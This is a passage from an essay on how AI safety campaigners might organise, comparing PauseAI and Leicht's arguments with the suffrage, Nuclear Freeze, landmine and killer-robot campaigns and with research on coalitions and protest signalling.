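Gamson studied organisations, not whole movements. His results, if they are right, are a reason for an organisation such as PauseAI to avoid faction fights, but they don't show that it should merge with a separate organisation such as a teachers' union. Steedly and Foley's finding on alliances is a reason for organisations to work together, but it doesn't show that they should merge either.

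The result on displacement matters when a group chooses what to demand. A pause on training more powerful AI would threaten companies less than abolishing them, because they could still sell the systems they already have. But a developer that has promised its investors superintelligence might not see much difference between the two.

### One dominant group or several

Political scientists have compared whole movements, mostly those seeking a state or more autonomy. Peter Krause's *Rebel Power* (2017) examines the Palestinian, Zionist, Algerian and Irish national movements. Krause argues that a movement is most likely to win a state when one of its groups is much stronger than the rest.

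The leaders of a dominant group have no serious rival and expect to govern the new state, so they gain the most from victory. When several groups are similarly strong, each can gain by overtaking the others, even if the movement suffers. One may wreck a ceasefire, for instance, because peace would benefit a rival. Krause thinks alliances between strong groups do little to solve this, because the allies still expect to compete for power.

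Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham reached an apparently opposite result in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011). She found that states made concessions more often to divided self-determination movements than to united ones. A government can use a concession to strengthen moderate factions and to find out what each faction will accept. However, concessions to united movements were more likely to settle the dispute.

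Krause and Cunningham can both be right because they measure different things. Krause mainly looks at outright victory, whereas Cunningham counts partial concessions, which may leave a movement far from its goal. For AI campaigners, a ban on superintelligence would be more like winning a state, and labels on AI-generated content more like winning the right to teach in a minority language. A divided AI movement might win many smaller laws, such as labelling rules, without ever getting the ban.

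These results apply only partly to AI groups. Nobody who leads an AI campaign expects to govern a country afterwards, which is the prize that drives rival groups in Krause's account. AI groups do compete for donors and press coverage, which could produce a milder version of the same behaviour. Dominance is also harder to achieve without violence. Algeria's National Liberation Front became dominant partly by killing members of a rival nationalist movement, while an AI group can only outgrow its rivals, merge with them or persuade them to close.

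Cunningham's explanation seems easier to apply to AI because it needs only an official who wants to satisfy some critics with small concessions. A government could set age limits on chatbots for parents and pass a labelling law for actors, then tell everyone else it had acted on AI. But separatists make demands of a state that usually wants to keep its territory, whereas AI campaigners often ask a government to regulate someone else. A minister may privately want that regulation, and would then find a movement that can agree on a text more useful than one whose factions need separate concessions.

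### American woman suffrage, 1869 to 1920

The campaign for women's votes in the US is a closer comparison, because it was peaceful and sought a change in the law. It also went through both forms of organisation.

The American women's suffrage movement split in 1869 over the Fifteenth Amendment, which would stop states from denying the vote because of race but not sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed the amendment unless it included women, and Stanton used openly racist arguments against it. They founded the National Woman Suffrage Association in May. Lucy Stone and others supported the amendment and founded the American Woman Suffrage Association in November. Stanton and Anthony's group wanted a federal amendment for women and also took up issues such as divorce. Stone's group focused more on the vote and worked mainly state by state.

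The two merged in 1890 as the National American Woman Suffrage Association. By then the Fifteenth Amendment had been law for twenty years, so the original quarrel mattered less. But the merger drove people out. Matilda Joslyn Gage, a longtime colleague of Stanton and Anthony, feared the influence of religious conservatives and left to start her own organisation. In 1896 the association voted to protect its message by disowning *The Woman's Bible*, in which Stanton, its first president, attacked religious teaching about women. Anthony argued against the vote.

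It also kept white southern members by letting southern branches exclude Black women. The organised groups stayed united partly by sacrificing the interests of people with less power inside them.

Unity didn't bring quick victories. By 1896 women could vote in four western states: Wyoming, Colorado, Utah and Idaho. No other state joined them until Washington in 1910. That fourteen-year gap strongly suggests that a single national organisation wasn't enough to win.

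The movement split again in the 1910s. Alice Paul and Lucy Burns ran the association's committee on Congress and in 1913 founded the Congressional Union, which soon broke away. They disagreed with the association over money and control, and over Paul's plan to campaign against all Democrats, including those who supported suffrage, because their party held power. The association wanted to stay nonpartisan and keep its allies. Paul's organisation became the National Woman's Party, and in January 1917 its members began picketing the White House, a militant tactic that the association publicly rejected.

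The association, meanwhile, became more centralised. In 1916 its president, Carrie Chapman Catt, presented a confidential plan that gave each state branch a particular job. Branches in states where women could already vote would press Congress for a federal amendment. Others would seek a referendum if they had a good chance of winning it, or partial voting rights if they did not. Leaders from at least 36 states, the number needed to ratify an amendment, agreed to take part.

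New York's voters approved women's suffrage in November 1917, and the House of Representatives passed the federal amendment two months later. The Senate rejected it in October 1918 and again in February 1919 before passing it that June. In August 1920, Tennessee became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it. The campaigners were divided even over ratification. Kate Gordon of Louisiana, a former officer of the association, campaigned against it because she wanted southern states to keep control over who could vote.

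The movement therefore won with two rival national organisations, one much larger than the other. Unity probably helped most with coordination. Ratification required victories in three-quarters of the states within a short time, and a national office with branches almost everywhere was well placed to organise them. The 1890 merger is harder to credit with the majority in Congress, because the First World War, the western states' experience and competition between the parties also influenced politicians. The history of one country is not enough to separate these causes, but this movement did stagnate after its merger and succeed after a later split.

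### PauseAI's disciplined federation

PauseAI has moved from a loose network towards central control. Joep Meindertsma started it on a Discord chat server in 2023. For a time about twenty people shared its leadership, and who attended varied from meeting to meeting. After a change of leadership in December 2025, a small paid team took over under a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who reports to a board. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can advise through a council. Freeman would probably approve of the written roles but would also ask whether members could remove the people who hold them, which an advisory council cannot do.

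Da Rui and Fournes make the case for this structure in a 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. National chapters run most of their own affairs, but they must not contradict a shared set of values, public positions and messaging guidelines, and they pass important press enquiries to the global office. That office can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name, and it was working to gain control of the websites and social media accounts that chapters use.

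This makes PauseAI a fairly strong federation. It can also coordinate. For a campaign around an AI summit in India, twelve chapters helped generate thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, though those numbers don't show that any representative changed position.

The federation makes one public demand, a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, and wants a binding treaty to secure it. Da Rui and Fournes think a movement needs something simple to rally around and cannot organise people behind a carefully qualified list of policies. In a reply to readers, a PauseAI organiser added that a precise demand makes a movement harder for political opponents to capture. This answers the problem of vague slogans well, since a company cannot easily claim to have paused while it trains a larger model.

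### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that building such a movement will probably do more harm than good. His main worry is that useful AI policies change faster than a mass movement can. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, would by now be defending a demand that newer technology had made obsolete. Members who joined to win one policy may see a change of policy as betrayal.

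Leicht compares this with Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one demand, but whose leaders could not transfer that support to another cause. Road safety campaigners could more easily move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI campaigners have no comparable measure of extinction risk.

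da Rui and Fournes reply that the pause is only a means of preventing catastrophe, and that they would support a better one if it appeared. They leave detailed policy to specialist organisations. That division of labour should help with technical changes, such as how a treaty defines a powerful model. It would help much less if a pause itself became the wrong demand. The organisation's name is its demand, and its volunteers joined on that basis, so Leicht's warning about betrayal would apply in full.

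Leicht also expects other causes to take over, because few people will join over a complicated argument about losing control of AI. Organisers will therefore recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or corporate power, and these concerns will gradually set the agenda. Comments about PauseAI lend this some support. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, although he said the chapter still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians. Someone who attended the February 2026 march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker there hadn't mentioned extinction at all.

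These are two people's impressions, but they concern the problem that PauseAI designed its rules to prevent. The charter and the licence can stop a chapter from campaigning for something else under PauseAI's name, but they can't make its members care about extinction. Expelling a large chapter would also greatly weaken the federation. The rules don't help if the drift begins at the centre, because the chapters would then be following the official message. In that case, chapter leaders may be a better safeguard than the licence. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing.

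Central control is also limited because PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. One reader argued that the public will not distinguish between the two organisations. Others objected to the way the head of PauseAI US publicly criticises other people in AI safety, while her staff defended her for confronting those who work at AI companies. The global office is likely to share the blame or credit for what PauseAI US says, which it cannot control, in the country where most of the leading developers are based.

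The two sides also disagree about whether persuading politicians requires an organised movement. According to Leicht, public support helped to persuade 99 senators to reject a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and it worked because it looked spontaneous. A politician who hears from 5,000 campaigners takes them as a sign that many more people agree. If AI safety funders had recruited those campaigners, the politician could dismiss them, and might then dismiss genuine public concern as well.

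da Rui and Fournes think private concern has little effect until someone organises it. They mention Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. One politician's remark is thin evidence, particularly since asking for public support is also a polite way to decline. A reader offered a counterexample, the US government's ban on an AI model called Fable, which no visible public constituency had demanded. Fournes accepted that governments sometimes act without public pressure, but replied that a later leader could undo such a decision just as quickly.

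Leicht would prefer many narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. It would be harder to capture all of these groups at once, and a mistake by one would do less damage to the others. But none of them would necessarily ask for limits on superintelligence, so somebody would still have to make that case. PauseAI expects policy experts, communicators and more radical activists to work separately, and doesn't propose to lead everyone who worries about AI. It refuses to ally with groups that it expects to encourage violence.

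PauseAI's finances may test its discipline sooner than any of these arguments do. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and in mid-2026 had enough money to last until October. da Rui and Fournes estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, and wanted about $1 million to grow as planned. One of its campaigns already uses fear of unemployment to introduce people to catastrophic risk. This may recruit people effectively, but an organisation that needs new supporters quickly will find it harder to turn away those who joined only because they worry about their jobs.

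## How coalitions form, share work and break up

PauseAI's global office can stop a chapter that breaks the rules from using the PauseAI name. The organisers of a coalition have much less power over their members, so they depend on each group still thinking that cooperation is worth its time and money. Groups tend to think so when they face a common danger or see a chance of winning. They often change their minds when the danger passes, the money runs short or some of them get what they wanted.

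### How coalitions form

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews the research on why separate groups join forces. A shared threat is one of the most common reasons. AIDS and the rise of the Christian Right led gay men and lesbians to cooperate much more than before. In Cleveland, chapters of the National Organization for Women had divided along class lines but united when anti-abortion campaigners tried to close local clinics.

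A threat isn't enough to bring groups together if they don't know each other. When day-care workers in Berlin went on strike, feminist organisations never joined them. They were busy with other issues, and nobody in both movements was there to argue the strikers' case. By contrast, past collaborations and the connections of just five activists explain which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the American war in Iraq. Van Dyke and Amos call such people bridge builders. A nurse who is active in her union and also volunteers for PauseAI could be one.

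Organisations that work on several issues join coalitions more readily than those with only one, which puts single-issue groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI at a disadvantage. Paid leaders and clear roles also make joining easier, because the group can send somebody to meetings. Groups that decide everything together find it harder, presumably because their delegate can agree to very little without consulting the other members.

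Researchers disagree about how much coalition members' beliefs need to overlap. Holly McCammon and Van Dyke compared earlier studies in 2010 and found that coalitions often formed where groups had both compatible beliefs and plenty of resources. But groups in the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century worked together without a shared set of beliefs. Farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the National Consumers' League wanted women to protect their households. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that loose alliances need little agreement, while people who meet every week to plan joint events need much more. An AI coalition that only signs letters can therefore include groups that would probably struggle to work together on a committee.

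Poorer groups sometimes change their demands to find allies. The Ogoni people of Nigeria wanted indigenous rights and autonomy, but put more emphasis on pollution and economic exploitation to win support from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. A residents' group that needs a national organisation's lawyers could easily do the same.

Most of this research starts with existing coalitions. It can identify the threat that brought the members together, but it provides much less evidence about how often groups face a similar threat and do nothing, as the Berlin feminists did.

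### Who does the work and who gets the credit

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who would all benefit from something often fail to help provide it, because each of them can free-ride, or enjoy it without contributing. If a coalition wins a law requiring safety tests for AI systems, the law protects the supporters of every member group, including groups that only lent their names.

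If a coalition has ten groups and every £1,000 spent on its campaign is worth £300 to each of them, the coalition as a whole gets £3,000 of value. But whichever group pays is £700 worse off, so a group that considers only its own interests will wait for another to pay. If one group cares five times as much as the others, it gets £1,500 of value from each £1,000 it spends. It will pay even if nobody else does, which gives the others even less reason to help.

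In 1966, Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO, whose largest members bore a disproportionate share of the cost. In a campaign coalition, free-riding can leave the best-staffed member in charge, and the members who let it do the work are in a weak position to object.

Olson's remedy was to reserve some benefits for those who contribute. A coalition can offer contributors committee seats, speaking slots at rallies or access to shared research. His theory predicts less cooperation than actually occurs, since many activists care about the cause for its own sake and don't want a reputation for shirking. Reputation matters more in a coalition of eight groups than in one of 500, where almost nobody knows who missed a meeting.

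A clear division of work also helps. Van Dyke and Amos report a comparison of 14 protest events, which found that coalitions brought out more people when one organisation led the planning and others concentrated on recruiting. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a group that has promised to fill ten coaches can't easily claim to have done its part if it only shares a post online.

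Allied groups may want the same law, but they also compete for money and volunteers from many of the same people. *Social Movement Industries* (Zald and McCarthy, 1979) compares movement organisations to firms in the same industry. This competition makes credit important. A group that spent six months on a bill has to tell its donors about that work, and a press release naming only the coalition doesn't help it much in doing so.

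Suzanne Staggenborg's 1986 study of the American pro-choice movement helps explain when such competition gets worse. As Van Dyke and Amos summarise it, pro-choice groups worked together when they faced cuts to public funding for abortions and when they had a chance to get rid of restrictive laws. Supporters give more when a victory or a defeat seems close, so the groups have less reason to fight over money. In quieter periods donations fall, and each organisation has to show why it deserves the money more than its allies do.

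Will Hathaway and David Meyer found in a 1993 study that peace groups lobbying Congress presented a united front to politicians but stressed their differences when they wrote to their own supporters. Groups can also limit competition by specialising. In *How to Save the World*, an essay on campaigns against nuclear weapons, Meyer describes how the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) worked through official channels while the Committee for Non-violent Action took direct action. People willing to sail into a nuclear test zone probably wouldn't have switched to lobbying, so neither group had much reason to worry about losing supporters to the other.

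### Why coalitions end

A coalition that forms against a threat may break up once its members no longer feel threatened, even if the threat remains. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House in 2008, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had not ended. Many of its supporters had seen Republican leadership as the problem, so the change of government reassured them.

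Other coalitions end when they lose funding. Trade unions paid for the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network's staff and communications for ten years, and the network collapsed when that support declined. Its members also disagreed about ideology and communicated badly. They had presumably disagreed earlier too, but then there were paid staff to smooth things over.

Sometimes a new issue makes old differences impossible to ignore. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, had worked with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion across the US in 1973, abortion became so central to feminism that Feminists for Life struggled to find partners.

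A partial win can also divide a coalition, because the members it satisfies may reasonably leave. A separate deal between one member and a company divides a coalition in much the same way.

One interfaith coalition managed these strains better than others by holding sessions where ordinary supporters questioned the people who acted for them, which kept the leaders close to the members' views. Trust also grows as groups work together. The Wisconsin groups began to support each other on issues where they had previously taken no position, so a coalition can have useful effects that last after it closes.

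### Movements with many centres

The anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine studied Pentecostal churches and the Black Power movement in *People, Power, Change* (1970), and saw advantages in having no central leadership. Both movements consisted of many groups that often split and multiplied, and both had several leaders, none of whom commanded the whole movement. Friendships, overlapping memberships, travelling speakers and shared events connected the groups.

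Gerlach and Hine argued that this structure makes a movement hard to suppress. The police can arrest a leader or close an organisation, but others carry on and may take over the work. If ten groups communicate only through a central office, they lose contact with each other if it closes. If each group has direct links with three others, the closure of any one leaves every other group with at least two contacts.

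Gerlach and Hine thought the structure also helped movements learn. One group can try a risky tactic, and the others can copy it if it works or disown it if it fails. Even splits can be useful, because a breakaway group may attract people who would never have joined the original. This is consistent with Gamson's finding that factional splits went with failure, because he counted whether particular organisations won, while Gerlach and Hine asked how whole movements grew. A split can easily ruin an organisation while helping the wider movement.

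Their argument is more convincing about how movements survive than about how they win. The many centres that keep a movement from being shut down also mean that nobody can promise a minister that the protests will stop. And most AI campaigners in democracies are more likely to run out of money or public attention than to be suppressed. Having many centres is little protection if the supporters of all of them lose interest at once, which is roughly what happened to the Nuclear Freeze.

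### The Nuclear Freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg, a young disarmament researcher, thought American peace groups needed an achievable common goal. In 1979 she considered two, halting the nuclear arms race and ending military intervention abroad, and chose the first. The groups already wanted the US to stop producing nuclear weapons. Her main change was to ask the Soviet Union to stop too, a proposal she expected most Americans to support.

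Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Three established peace groups and her own institute published it in April 1980. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace organisations first, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and only then take the issue into elections.

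Local enthusiasts went ahead and put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981. It chose St. Louis for its headquarters, turning down offers from groups on the East Coast, because it wanted to look mainstream.

The Nuclear Freeze campaign's national office could do little more than advise local groups. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015) describes thousands of loosely coordinated local organisations. In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont voted for a freeze. By the middle of that year, the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts.

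The International Disarmament Institute estimates that between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament. It was the largest political rally in American history at the time. The organisers came from separate groups. The Foreign Policy Association names Cora Weiss of Riverside Church, David Cortright of SANE and Terry Provance of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, among the people the movement owed most to.

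That autumn the freeze won referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. Polls in 1982 and 1983 put support at about 72%. Churches, nurses, teachers, 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO endorsed it. The Reagan administration organised officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other departments to speak against the campaign, and Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The campaign's structure probably helped it withstand the accusation, because people were unlikely to believe that Moscow controlled town meetings in Vermont.

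Congress was more difficult. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but only after accepting an amendment that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution called for negotiations and did not itself stop any weapon. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile of the kind a freeze would have prevented. Members could therefore tell campaigners they had voted for the freeze and everyone else they were strong on defence. The Senate rejected a freeze that autumn.

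The nuclear freeze campaign still had plenty of people in 1984. Its electoral arm, Freeze Voter, had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states, and the Democrats put the freeze in their platform. But press coverage had fallen quickly after 1983, NATO had begun to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Reagan won re-election easily. The campaign shrank, and in 1987 it merged with SANE. The combined organisation, later renamed Peace Action, still exists.

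Randy Kehler, the first coordinator of the Nuclear Freeze campaign, told ZNetwork that its legacy was so many groups, largely aligned, working on a subject the public had been silent about. His interviewer added that the campaign had ended too fast for a postmortem.

### What the Freeze's structure explains

The timing of mobilisation against nuclear weapons had much more to do with politics than with organisation. Meyer argues that people mobilise when experts and politicians disagree among themselves and the losing side turns to the public for help. In 1980 an arms treaty had stalled, and the incoming administration talked about winning a nuclear war. People stop mobilising when governments again seem able to manage the danger.

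Reagan gave them reasons to think so quite early. In April 1982 he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won, and in May, a month before the New York rally, he announced new arms talks. By 1985 American and Soviet officials were negotiating and their leaders were meeting. The danger remained, but people had less reason to demonstrate.

Other peace organisations with different structures also grew and then declined. SANE, a single national organisation, peaked at 100,000 members in 1984, according to EBSCO. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which also had individual members and a national leadership, grew rapidly in the early 1980s and shrank later in the decade. If the Freeze had declined because it was a loose coalition, these organisations should have done noticeably better.

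The loose structure helps explain how far the campaign spread. Local groups could take the demand to a town meeting, a parish or a union branch without asking the national office in St. Louis. A disciplined federation might have stopped the western Massachusetts vote, which gave the campaign its first important victory.

It also helps explain why support was so weak in places. Many of the organisations that endorsed the freeze had never taken a position on defence before. Signing required little of them and did not oblige them to fight over the wording of a House amendment or the budget for a missile. When press coverage faded, they could go back to nursing standards or teachers' pay. A unified movement would have kept its specialists at work, but it would probably never have attracted the nurses and teachers.

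Historians disagree about how much the campaign achieved. Wittner, who is sympathetic to it, thinks it eventually succeeded. He notes that in late 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said Western antiwar groups had influenced his thinking. Wittner writes that by the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons.

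That is good evidence that the campaign influenced both leaders, but it doesn't show how much. Gorbachev also had a stagnant economy that could not easily afford an arms race. Meyer is more cautious, crediting the movement with helping to restore arms control but noting that military spending rose and the new missiles went to Europe anyway. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* attributes the movement's decline partly to its own success, but allows that nobody may ever know exactly why it declined.

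An AI coalition should probably expect the same difficulty. If governments open talks on superintelligence, many supporters will relax and stop paying attention long before anyone signs a treaty, so the campaigners will need enough permanent staff to follow the negotiations.

### Landmines and killer robots

Two other disarmament coalitions had similar structures but, so far, very different results. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. It grew to more than a thousand groups, which kept their own leaders and budgets but agreed on one demand, a complete ban on antipersonnel mines.

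At first governments discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 they tightened the rules but did not ban the weapon. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW and sign it by the end of 1997. At the final talks in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so the US could not block the text when it failed to get the exceptions it wanted. That December, 122 states signed the treaty. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, received that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

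The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013 and opposes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots* lists Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams chairs, among the campaign's members. The landmine campaign therefore supplied people with experience of linking groups. By August 2024, Stop Killer Robots had more than 250 member organisations in over 70 countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2024).

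It has also attracted many governments. In 2023, 164 states backed the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023). By September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that supported moving to treaty negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the CCW. Meanwhile, Russia, the US and others had weakened the text under discussion by removing references to how reliable and predictable the weapons should be.

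The CCW's members ended their review conference on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. They decided instead to spend two more years working on a possible accord, which may or may not be binding. Any one of the 128 members can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel oppose that approach.

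A coalition similar to the landmine campaign has recruited hundreds of groups and won over most governments, but it still has no treaty after 13 years. The most obvious difference between the two is the voting rule. Campaigners have long known this. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned the CCW that willing states would go elsewhere if it kept talking. In 2021, after another failed review conference, the campaign said in a statement published by UNA-UK that a minority of states was using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. After the November conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue to another forum.

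Even with majority voting, the CCW might not have agreed to start negotiations in September. The 70 members that supported them at the time made up 55% of the total, and a two-thirds rule would have required 86. But Canada needed only a respectable number of governments willing to come to a separate meeting, and campaigners against killer robots appear to have that already. They still lack a government that will host the negotiations and stake its reputation on a deadline.

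The weapons also differ. By the 1990s landmines had maimed many thousands of civilians, whom campaigners could introduce to diplomats, and many armies could manage without the mines. Autonomous weapons are new and harder to define, and the countries developing them expect them to become more useful. A treaty without those countries might create some stigma, as the landmine treaty did, but it would mostly bind states that weren't building the weapons. This problem would be much worse for a ban on superintelligence, because a single country outside the treaty might defeat its purpose.

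Even the landmine treaty is less secure than it was. ThePrint mentions recent European withdrawals over the threat from Russia. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave in 2025 because they feared invasion more than they valued the ban, and a coalition of charities could do little to change that.

### Leicht's case for specialised groups

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht doubts that AI safety groups should look united, and argues that they are formally separate but too alike to benefit from their separation. The same few funders, notably Open Philanthropy, decided which organisations to start. Staff came from a small set of universities and training programmes, and founders copied whatever had worked elsewhere. Politicians therefore see a single bloc and blame all of it when one group makes a mistake.

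Leicht's example is SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some organisations took a big risk on it, and by his account the backlash hurt most of the others too.

Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of a damaging scandal in a given year, and the scandals are independent. If politicians treat the groups as separate, each has a 10% risk of being damaged that year. If a scandal in one group damages them all, each has a 65% risk.

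Leicht wants groups to specialise in two ways. First, they should take up distinct political positions or subjects. A conservative Christian group could talk about protecting creation while a left-wing one attacks the power of technology companies. One organisation could ally with workers who fear losing their jobs, and another could advise security officials about criminals using AI. A single organisation would struggle to do both, because officials might distrust advisers who sounded hostile to technology in general.

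He would also separate the kinds of work. Many AI safety organisations present the views of leading scientists, research policy, lobby politicians and campaign in public, and these activities can interfere with one another. Opponents can dismiss a neutral scientific summary if its authors are also lobbying for a bill. Campaigners have to sound more moderate than they would like because their colleagues need meetings with ministers.

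Specialised groups could take bigger risks. Leicht thinks, for instance, that an AI safety organisation started in 2023 and aimed at Donald Trump's supporters would have looked like a good idea in hindsight. If Trump had lost, that group would have suffered, but the others could have pointed out that they had nothing to do with it. He says this would be believable only if the groups sometimes had real disagreements in public.

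This is close to Gerlach and Hine's network of many centres, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Coalitions last longer when their members trust each other, and groups that regularly criticise one another to protect their own reputations may find it hard to act together before an important vote. Specialisation also doesn't remove free-riding, because a group working on jobs and a group working on cybercrime could each assume that somebody else is handling rules for the most powerful models.

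One reader of Leicht's essay valued the present lack of infighting and suggested a compromise. Small organisations could present themselves as conservative, for example, while their staff quietly kept in touch with allies on the other side. Leicht had already rejected pretence as rarely effective and even more rarely believable. He is probably right, since one leaked email would confirm suspicions that the groups were a single bloc.

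Funding is the hardest part of making the groups independent. Leicht admits that organisations can't just decide to have more funders, although he hopes that a group specialising in labour or security could attract donors who would never fund AI safety. Until that happens, much of the groups' independence will be nominal. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly another important funder of AI safety, and its collapse in 2022 hurt many organisations at once, whatever their work. Groups with separate donors would be much harder to ruin, and harder for a company to influence, than groups that share the same donors.

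Leicht's examples make the proposal plausible but don't test it. Research on coalitions is also limited. Maraam Dwidar, who spent seven years studying some 1,700 American advocacy coalitions, writes in *Power to the Partners*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that there is little evidence on whether or how working in coalition brings success.

### How coalitions fail

The safeguards below come mostly from campaigners' experience and common sense. Sandoval's *Book review of Amanda Tattersall’s Power in Coalition* calls the first failure a token coalition, where support consists only of logos on a letterhead.

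| Failure | Early sign | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Token coalition | Groups sign quickly and never ask what they should do | Ask each group to choose a task when it joins |
| Free-riding | The same two groups do all the work | Share out named jobs and keep committee seats for groups that do them |
| Control by the richest member | One group pays the staff and drafts every statement | Find several funders and elect the committee |
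| Rivalry over credit | Members announce joint work as their own | Agree in advance who speaks and how to name everyone involved |
| Split after a partial win | Members give different answers when asked what would satisfy them | Agree on the least they will accept and on the next demand |
| Separate deal | One member stops reporting its meetings with a company | Require members to tell their allies before they negotiate |
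| Fading threat | Attendance drops after an election or a reassuring speech | Keep a small permanent staff and the contacts needed to start again |
| Blocked forum | More governments agree each year, but one can still veto | Set a date for moving the talks and find a government to host them |

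## How unity, numbers and diversity affect officials

Most of what AI campaigners want depends on legislators, governors and regulators who have no obligation to help them. These officials seldom know exactly what the public thinks about an issue, so they look for clues, such as protests and joint letters.

### What an official can learn from a protest

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protests influence people in power when the protesters display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, connect each of these with something a politician needs to know to be re-elected. The size of the crowd suggests how many voters care. Calm behaviour suggests that the protesters are respectable and that other voters might support them. If they all have the same message, the politician knows what they want. If they have marched before and plan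 to march again, they will probably still care on election day.

A joint letter gives officials some of the same information with less effort. Signing takes a few minutes, so 500 signatures are weak evidence of commitment. Adding up the groups' memberships can also overstate how many people they represent, because ten groups with 50,000 members each may have far fewer than 500,000 members between them if many people belong to several.

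Which groups endorse a bill can matter more than how many do. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill on AI testing is popular with voters in general, and a 50% chance that only the left likes it. A progressive group would endorse the bill either way, so she learns nothing from its endorsement. A conservative church group has a 60% chance of endorsing the bill if it is generally popular and a 20% chance if only the left likes it. If the church group endorses it, the senator should raise her estimate that the bill is generally popular from 50% to 75%.

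This works only if she believes the church group might have refused to sign. If it signs whatever its allies send, or depends on the same donor as the progressive group, she has much less reason to change her mind.

### Why unity and diversity can conflict

Unlikely allies make support look broad, but they tend to want different things. If a union, a church and a group worried about extinction each add a paragraph to a letter to a senator, the senator learns that many kinds of people are unhappy but may not know which vote they want. The allies can avoid this by making one demand and explaining their different reasons elsewhere.

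Groups can make the same demand without merging, and merging doesn't guarantee a consistent message, because spokespeople for a single organisation can contradict each other. Wouters and Walgrave give two reasons why unity should persuade politicians. First, a clear message is easier to act on, which requires only that groups agree on their demand. Second, unity suggests a well-organised group that could campaign against a politician or bargain with one. The second reason gives a unified movement some advantage, although a coalition can get part of it by choosing somebody to negotiate.

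### An experiment with Belgian politicians

Wouters and Walgrave tested Tilly's idea between March and May 2015 on 269 Belgian politicians, including members of the national and regional parliaments, ministers and party leaders. Of those contacted, 65% took part. Researchers visited the participants in their offices and showed each of them two invented television reports, about a minute long, on a march for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure.

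There were 32 versions of the report, covering every combination of five features that could each be high or low. The march had either about 500 people, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, more than expected. It was peaceful or ended with broken shop windows and arrests. The marchers either had another protest planned or did not. They were either united in wanting a better asylum policy or divided, with some marching for peace in Syria instead. To vary diversity, the report described the marchers as either all asylum seekers or a mixture of asylum seekers, Belgian sympathisers and various associations.

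Each politician saw two reports that were opposites in every respect, and answered six questions after each report on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions covered how important the issue seemed, how far the politician agreed with the marchers, and whether they might act, for example by asking a question in parliament. The table gives the average difference each feature made, in points on that scale. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

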